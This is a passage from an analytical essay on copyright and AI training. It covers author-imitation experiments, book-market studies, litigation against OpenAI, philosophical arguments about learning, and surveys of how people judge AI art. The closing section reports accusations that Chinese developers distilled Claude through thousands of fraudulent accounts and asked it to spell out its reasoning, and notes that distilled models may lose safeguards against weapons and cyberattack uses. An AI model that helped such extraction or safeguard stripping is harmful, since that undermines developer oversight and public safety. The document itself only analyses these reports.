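The experiment is good evidence that training on an author's books makes a model much better at imitating that author, even when it doesn't repeat the author's sentences. It is weaker evidence that readers would abandon the author. The human passages were also imitations, so readers compared the model with people trying to sound like Atwood, not with Atwood herself. They judged passages rather than whole novels. They also didn't know who had written what, whereas people often choose a novel by the name on the cover. Chakrabarty and colleagues take their results as a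 challenge to Chhabria's view that famous authors are fairly safe, but a blind test hides the author's name, which is a famous author's main protection.

The experiment also doesn't answer Chhabria's last question. All the models, including the prompted ones, had probably already trained on many copyrighted books, so the results don't show how well a model would write without training on any.

### What has happened to book sales

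In a study of 10 million books, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that releases of new e-books on Amazon rose steeply after ChatGPT appeared. A chart in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) shows about 120,000 a month in late 2022, and FlowingData reports more than 300,000 a month by the end of 2025. Amazon said its own figures didn't show as much growth, but wouldn't share them.

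AI-assisted books got lower ratings than human-written ones but still sold modestly. The economists considered their arrival good on the whole and concluded that AI had not displaced authors who were active before large language models.

That conclusion is the strongest evidence against dilution so far, but it concerns established authors, whom Chhabria expected to do relatively well. It leaves out new writers who give up because nobody notices their first novels.

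*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by a team that included Chakrabarty, gives more cause for concern. The researchers ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon from 2023 to 2026 and matched the novels to daily sales records. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Those with more than 25 percent AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but some sold well. Eight such books linked to one top author earned $1.7 million in a year, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

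Over the period studied, the number of books that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by about 54 percent. An average can fall because many new books sell little, whoever writes them. A more telling result is that books with no AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread furthest. This is still a correlation, and people who mass-produce novels may choose genres that are already getting crowded.

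AI detection is another weak point. In the reader experiment, a leading detector detected 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. If many self-publishers fine-tune their models, the market study counted some AI-written books as human.

Both market studies may be right. One covers Amazon's books broadly and finds that established authors have held on. The other finds that human-written books are losing ground in self-published genre fiction, where books are cheap and readers get through many of them. That pattern would fit Chhabria's prediction fairly well, though neither study shows how much of the competition depends on training with copyrighted books.

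The authors suing OpenAI wanted to use the second study, and Chakrabarty is one of their experts. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to exclude it, contending that the authors' lawyers had funded it. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On October 2, 2026, the authors said they would no longer rely on the study, and four days later Stein barred them from citing it and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) notes that Stein granted the request because nobody opposed it. He did not decide who had funded the study or whether its findings are correct, and he did not rule on any other evidence of market harm. The order deprives the book authors of evidence on the question that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had neglected.

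### A difference of degree or of kind

Suppose a free course teaches a million people to write competent thrillers using books from public libraries. Established thriller writers might lose as much business as they would to a chatbot, but they would have no legal claim, because nobody on the course copied anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this, but argue that AI is different because a developer has to copy the books first.

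At most, scale weakens the excuse for making a copy, but it doesn't make learning itself unlawful. The weaker excuse is a reason to treat a developer's dataset more strictly than the pages Didion typed, whether or not the model learns as she did.

Whether large-scale writing differs in kind from what people have always done depends partly on who is writing. Someone who uses a model to publish 200 novels a year is doing something no student could do, but 200 people who each publish one novel with a model's help are doing what novelists have always done, with a better tool. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that people use these models to create, which is a good reply for the 200 novelists but less convincing for the person who publishes 200 books and may not have read them all. Yet an author whose sales fall may be equally badly off either way, and under Chhabria's theory, only the sales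 matter.

### Copyright as a remedy for displacement

Even if AI-written books drive authors out of work, copyright may be a poor way to help them. The next Agatha Christie, whose career worried Chhabria most, may not have published anything yet. If so, she owns no book in the training data and would have no infringement claim or licence fee. Christie's heirs might collect a payment, though Chhabria thought their sales were safe.

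Licences wouldn't necessarily reduce the competition human authors face either. A developer that pays for every book it trains on can still release a model that writes a million romances. If models trained on public-domain and licensed text become good enough to do the same, authors will face that competition and have no claim against the developer.

The case for using copyright anyway is that it exists to give people a reason to write, and courts must already consider markets under the fourth fair-use factor. Licence fees would replace some of the income that established authors lose. Chhabria also had to decide the dispute in front of him and could not design a fund for struggling novelists. A judge in that position would find it hard to justify ignoring a large loss merely because no earlier technology had caused one.

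Copyright fits best when a company fine-tunes a model on one writer's books to produce imitations. That writer is also the one most likely to lose sales, so Sag's objection about collective harm is much weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues think such fine-tuning should not be fair use. For general models, they suggest requiring developers to block imitations of individual authors, or making fair use depend on prominently labeling the text as AI-generated. People can get around blocks by rewording their requests. A label might help human authors if readers care who wrote a book, but the experiment can't show whether they do, and some readers might buy the AI version anyway because it is cheaper.

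The Justice Department would leave any major change to Congress, and President Trump has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing. The department also warns that compulsory payments could drive out all but the largest technology companies. A levy that rises with a developer's revenue would reduce that danger. It could also support new writers who cannot claim damages for infringement because they have never had a book in a training set.

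## Why people may learn freely, and whether the reasons extend to machines

There are at least four reasons to let people learn freely, and not all of them hold when a company trains a model. Nobody owns ideas. Learning is good for the people who do it. Authors who learned from earlier writers can't fairly refuse later ones the same chance. And if authors could charge readers for what they learned from a book, a court would have to find out what each reader had learned.

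### Reasons that concern the learner

Enforcing a fee for learning would mean asking people what they remember and where their thoughts came from. Few people would tolerate this, and the research on unconscious copying suggests that many couldn't answer accurately. The objection doesn't always hold, since Robert Martin had to pay his former employer for using a client list he had memorized. But he had learned the list in confidence, and the court didn't need to examine his mind to see which clients had followed him.

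This reason doesn't extend to models, because an engineer can search a training set for a novel and measure how much of the novel the parameters retain without intruding on anyone's thoughts. It does apply to the people who use models. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a stranger, so checking outputs can threaten privacy more than checking datasets, which is a problem for developers who want courts to concentrate on outputs.

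Training can be good for a model, as learning is good for a person, only if the model has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. The makers of Udio, a music generator, compared it to students who listen to music and study scores. Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use “Fair” for AI (and When Is It “Use”)?*, objects that defenders of training assume too much when they describe programs as "listening" or "studying", because these are things that beings with moral status do.

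Boyd's objection defeats any argument that relies on those words. But even a model with interests would not be entitled to free copies. Students at Georgia State University had a strong interest in their education, and the court still ruled against 11 of the excerpts their teachers had given them.

The argument is stronger when it rests on the people who use models. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain a lease learns something, whatever happens inside the model, though a user who only wants a lease written may learn nothing. But a business that serves learners usually still has to pay its suppliers. A textbook publisher, for example, pays for the photographs it prints. Users' interest in learning is a reason to keep chatbots available and affordable, and a licence fee would threaten that only if it were high.

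### Learning from earlier authors and teaching later ones

A crime novelist who learned from hundreds of other people's books can't reasonably forbid newcomers to learn the same way. Nearly every writer learns from earlier books and adds new ones that others can learn from, so nearly every writer gains when such learning is free.

Developers take from the same supply, but people disagree about whether they give enough back. Authors can use chatbots too, and anyone may borrow from output that nobody owns. Crawford and Schultz (2024) point out in *The Work of Copyright Law in the Age of Generative AI* that copyright is supposed to encourage human creativity, while algorithms "do not have incentives". Letting a student read freely may help produce a future author, but a model needs no encouragement to write. But the companies that build models respond to incentives, and free training presumably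 encourages them to build more.

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, mentions fan fiction writers who took their stories off public websites and others who wrote sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data. Human readers lose the withdrawn stories too. If many authors withdrew their work, training without consent would leave people with less to learn from.

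### Ideas without owners

If nobody owns ideas, it doesn't matter who or what learns them. Anyone may use the trick of hiding a murderer among the apparent victims, so a program that learns it from detective novels wrongs no novelist. Lemley and Casey rely on this argument, which applies fully to machines. It doesn't cover expression that a model retains, or excuse a company that pirated the novels.

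*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes abandoning this principle for generated works. Under its rule, an output would infringe an existing work if the model could not have generated the output without that work in its training data, even if the two look nothing alike. If the same rule applied to people, Joan Didion might have infringed Hemingway's copyright whenever she wrote a sentence that depended on what she had learned by typing out his stories. A legislature could apply the rule to machines alone, but it would need some other reason for treating them differently.

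The rule might also protect fewer authors than it seems to, because its effect in a large dataset depends on whether other works could have supplied the same material. Other works could usually replace those of a writer of conventional romances, but perhaps not those of a highly original writer.

### Labour, consent and exploitation

In *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze defends the artists who accuse image generators of stealing. Goetze accepts that developers haven't deprived anyone of an original picture, and that generators copy whole pictures too rarely for plagiarism to be the main complaint. What they steal, on this account, is labour. The argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

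1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. If they work on materials they have a right to use, they own what they make.
3. Artists work with ideas, stories and techniques that belong to everyone, so they own their pictures.
4. A developer who uses the pictures without permission is like someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain.

Artists also learn from pictures that other artists own, so the argument seems to imply that they are thieves too. Goetze replies that artists share their work expecting it to inspire others, and by custom nobody needs permission to be inspired. No such custom covered collecting billions of pictures to train an image generator, so Goetze concludes that developers needed explicit consent. Goetze compares the artists to people who post personal details on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, and the company then uses those details to target advertising.

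This helps explain why many artists feel betrayed. Goetze quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who said of her work in the training data, "It feels like my identity." But a practice isn't forbidden just because no custom permits it. No custom covered image search when it was new, and few people think that search engines needed every photographer's consent. The argument also depends on when an artist published. Someone who put pictures online in 2015 could hardly have expected image generators, while someone who does so today knows that developers collect pictures. Even so, knowing this doesn't mean agreeing to it, especially for artists who must show their work online to find clients.

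Most uses of published work have never required consent. A pacifist poet can't stop a general from studying the poems or a hostile critic from quoting them. Goetze answers that developers ignored artists' wishes so systematically that they damaged the artists' self-respect, which an occasional unwelcome reader does not do. That may be true of some artists, but it would be hard to base a rule on it, because people differ greatly in what they find disrespectful.

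Goetze also argues that image generators take income and opportunities from artists, many of whom earn little, and pass the benefits to large technology companies. Royalties wouldn't fix this, in Goetze's view, because the generators would still produce pictures much faster than people can. But a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would do the same harm, so this objection to displacing artists doesn't depend on theft.

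Exploitation is a more promising charge than theft. A company can exploit people without taking anything from them if it uses its stronger position to keep nearly all of a gain that depends on their work. Goetze compares this pattern to colonial conquest, in which a powerful group seizes a resource, declares a right to it and keeps the profits. The comparison is extreme, because colonized people lost their land while artists still have their pictures. But the imbalance is real, since the book licences that Meta considered buying would have cost a tiny fraction of the revenue it expected from generative AI.

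One can make this charge without believing that artists own their work in Locke's sense. In an essay on the website Red Sails, Clarissou calls the artists' reaction reactionary, partly because they treat their work as private property, but accepts that one can legitimately criticize how the technology fits into systems of exploitation. If the wrong is exploitation, the natural remedy is a fairer share of the gains, which authors could receive as a group without each having a right to forbid training.

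### The cost of controlling analysis

Defenders of free training worry that a right to refuse it would also let authors block research. Chakrabarty's team taught GPT-4o to imitate 30 authors, in an experiment whose results help authors in court. If authors had an absolute right to refuse training, any of the 30 could have blocked the part of the experiment that involved them. A broader right over all computer analysis would let a publisher stop researchers from measuring how much of a novel a model had memorized, or historians from counting how often old magazines mentioned women scientists.

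Creators might not control such a right anyway, because many sign their copyrights over to publishers, studios or record companies. Goetze discusses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued long before ChatGPT that copyright online serves large corporations more than individual artists and scholars, and slows creative work. According to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, technology platforms have for decades enforced copyright for powerful corporations at the expense of independent artists, such as music remixers and fan fiction writers.

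The public also has an interest in access to knowledge. A person who lives far from a good library can ask a chatbot what historians think caused a war and get an answer that draws on books the person could never afford. Anyone was always free to use the facts and theories in those books, but finding them took time and money. A chatbot is less dependable than a library, though, because it can be wrong and its owner can raise the price or withdraw it.

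These are strong arguments against giving authors control over every kind of analysis, but much weaker ones against a right that covers only commercial training of generative models and exempts research. The European Union's copyright directive already treats scientific research more leniently than commercial text and data mining. A public benefit also does not determine who should pay for it; hospitals, for example, benefit the public and still pay for medicines.

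### Whether a machine can choose to copy

In American law, a person directly infringes copyright only by a volitional act, roughly one that the person wills. Courts have generally held that a machine that copies automatically has no volition, so the company that provides it isn't directly liable for the copies. In *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, Chatterjee and Fromer (2019) question this by distinguishing what a mental state feels like from what it does. For example, pain is unpleasant and also makes people pull their hands away from a stove, and a machine might pull away without feeling anything.

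Chatterjee and Fromer think copyright probably concerns only what a mental state does. Michael Bolton was liable for copying a song even if he didn't know he was copying it, so the law evidently doesn't require awareness. They suggest that volition might consist of the ability to judge whether a work is likely to be protected and to refuse to copy it. An ordinary photocopier lacks this ability, but GPT-4.1 has it at least some of the time, since it refused to continue a Harry Potter novel after the first chapter.

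On this view, OpenAI could be directly liable for copies its model makes for users, as it would be for copies made by an employee. Chatterjee and Fromer admit that such a rule might discourage companies from building machines that can refuse. The rule would make little difference to training, because people at the company choose which books to copy.

Congress has previously rejected a sharp distinction between human and mechanical readers. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the music, because people couldn't read them. A year later Congress gave composers control over mechanical reproductions and set up a compulsory licence for the manufacturers.

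Chatterjee and Fromer tentatively suggest that consciousness may matter when the law gives someone rights, as it does to authors, while function may be enough when the law protects other people from someone's actions. If so, a model might be able to infringe copyright without having any freedom to learn. Developers would then do better to claim that freedom for themselves or their users than for the model.

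### How people judge the same picture

In *AI Artists on the Stand* (Avery and Schuster, 2025), 397 US residents read about a company that wanted advertising images in the style of a painter named Jessica Cassatt. Half read that a human designer had made the images, and half read that an AI had. In both versions, the maker drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings. Both groups saw the same images and rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 to 6.

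| Statement | Human designer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| It was ethical to create the new image | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Using it was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |
| It took more effort than the original | 2.32 | 1.19 |
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |

A second experiment, in which the company was a small business, gave much the same results for similarity and infringement. Avery and Schuster call the difference a bias but don't claim it is unjust. The difference in similarity ratings looks like a mistake, because the pictures were identical, but the difference in ethics ratings may not be, since people can reasonably disagree about whether it matters who made a picture. The human designer also scored slightly below the midpoint of 3 for ethics and fairness, so participants had some doubts about imitating Cassatt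 whether a person or a machine did it.

The experiment doesn't isolate learning, because participants judged a story in which someone learned from an artist, imitated her and used the result in an advertisement. They may have objected to only part of it. They also thought the AI's image had taken much less effort, which could explain some of their disapproval. In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia ran a simulated lawsuit with a similar result. People rated the same work as less accomplished and more infringing, and were less likely to consider it fair use, when they were told that an AI had made it.

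Knowing how training works seems to make people more critical of AI art. *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (Scientific American, 2026), by the researcher Ionela Bara, describes an experiment in which 100 people saw AI-generated pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them first read that the program had trained on a large dataset of art. They found the pictures just as attractive as the other half did but less morally acceptable, especially if someone made money or gained prestige from them. Nobody read a similar account of how art students learn by copying old masters, so the result may partly reflect a dislike of imitation in general. In another of Bara's experiments, people who hadn't read the explanation showed no strong automatic preference for human or AI art.

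General respect for copyright is unlikely to explain these judgments. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2025) cite a finding that 51 percent of European adults illegally downloaded or streamed something in 2014, and note that people often see nothing wrong with breaking intellectual property law. Artists disagree about whether AI learns as people do. Of 20 novice artists interviewed for *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), eight said AI differs from people in how it copies, and four said it learns to paint much as people do.

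### Learning from a competitor's model

AI companies face the same question when a rival trains on their models' answers, which is called distillation. For example, a developer might send another company's chatbot 100,000 programming questions and train its own model on the solutions. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using output to train competing models. Meta dropped a similar ban when it released Llama 3.1 in 2024.

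In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax held over 13 million of the exchanges and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers.

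Three US security agencies supported these complaints in September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names six companies, including Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation.

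Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on millions of works without asking the authors, so critics could call the companies' complaints hypocritical. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

One reply is that customers agree to the companies' terms, whereas someone who buys a novel makes no promise to its author. The freedom to learn from published works has never included a right to private lessons, and a chef who publishes a cookbook may still keep competitors out of the kitchen. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. Martindale (2026) observes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is much harder to stop developers from buying other people's conversations with a model. A developer who does this may never have agreed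 to Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic considers that wrong too, it needs a reason other than the contract, and authors might be able to use the same reason. A company that relies on its own terms should also respect the terms of websites that prohibit automated copying.

Another reply is that the Chinese companies got access dishonestly. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got around this with resellers and false accounts. Using a false identity to get into a lecture is wrong even if everyone is free to use what the lecturer says. Judge Alsup made much the same distinction in *Bartz* when he approved Anthropic's training but not its pirated library. A company can therefore consistently defend training and condemn fraudulent accounts, as long as it also condemns pirate libraries. This is harder for OpenAI, which is asking Judge Stein to treat its downloads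 from Library Genesis as part of training.

The companies also have a security argument that novelists cannot make. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that foreign governments could use these models for surveillance and war. These dangers are serious, but a powerful model trained without distillation could pose them too. The dangers also hardly explain why the terms apply to American competitors with their own safeguards.

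Anthropic's remaining complaint is that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Book authors say much the same about models that learned to write from their work. The usual defences of training also work for distillers, who can say that they took methods nobody owns and that the borrowed text was a tiny part of their data. The security agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens. Even 10 billion would be less than 0.03 percent of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. If such a small share can still matter because the text is unusually useful, the same may be true of well-written novels.

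The clearest difference is that distillers build a direct substitute for the model they learned from, much as ROSS built a rival to Westlaw. An AI company can object to distillation for that reason and still defend its training on novels, if its chatbot doesn't replace them. It would have more trouble defending its training on news articles, because many people now ask a chatbot for the news.
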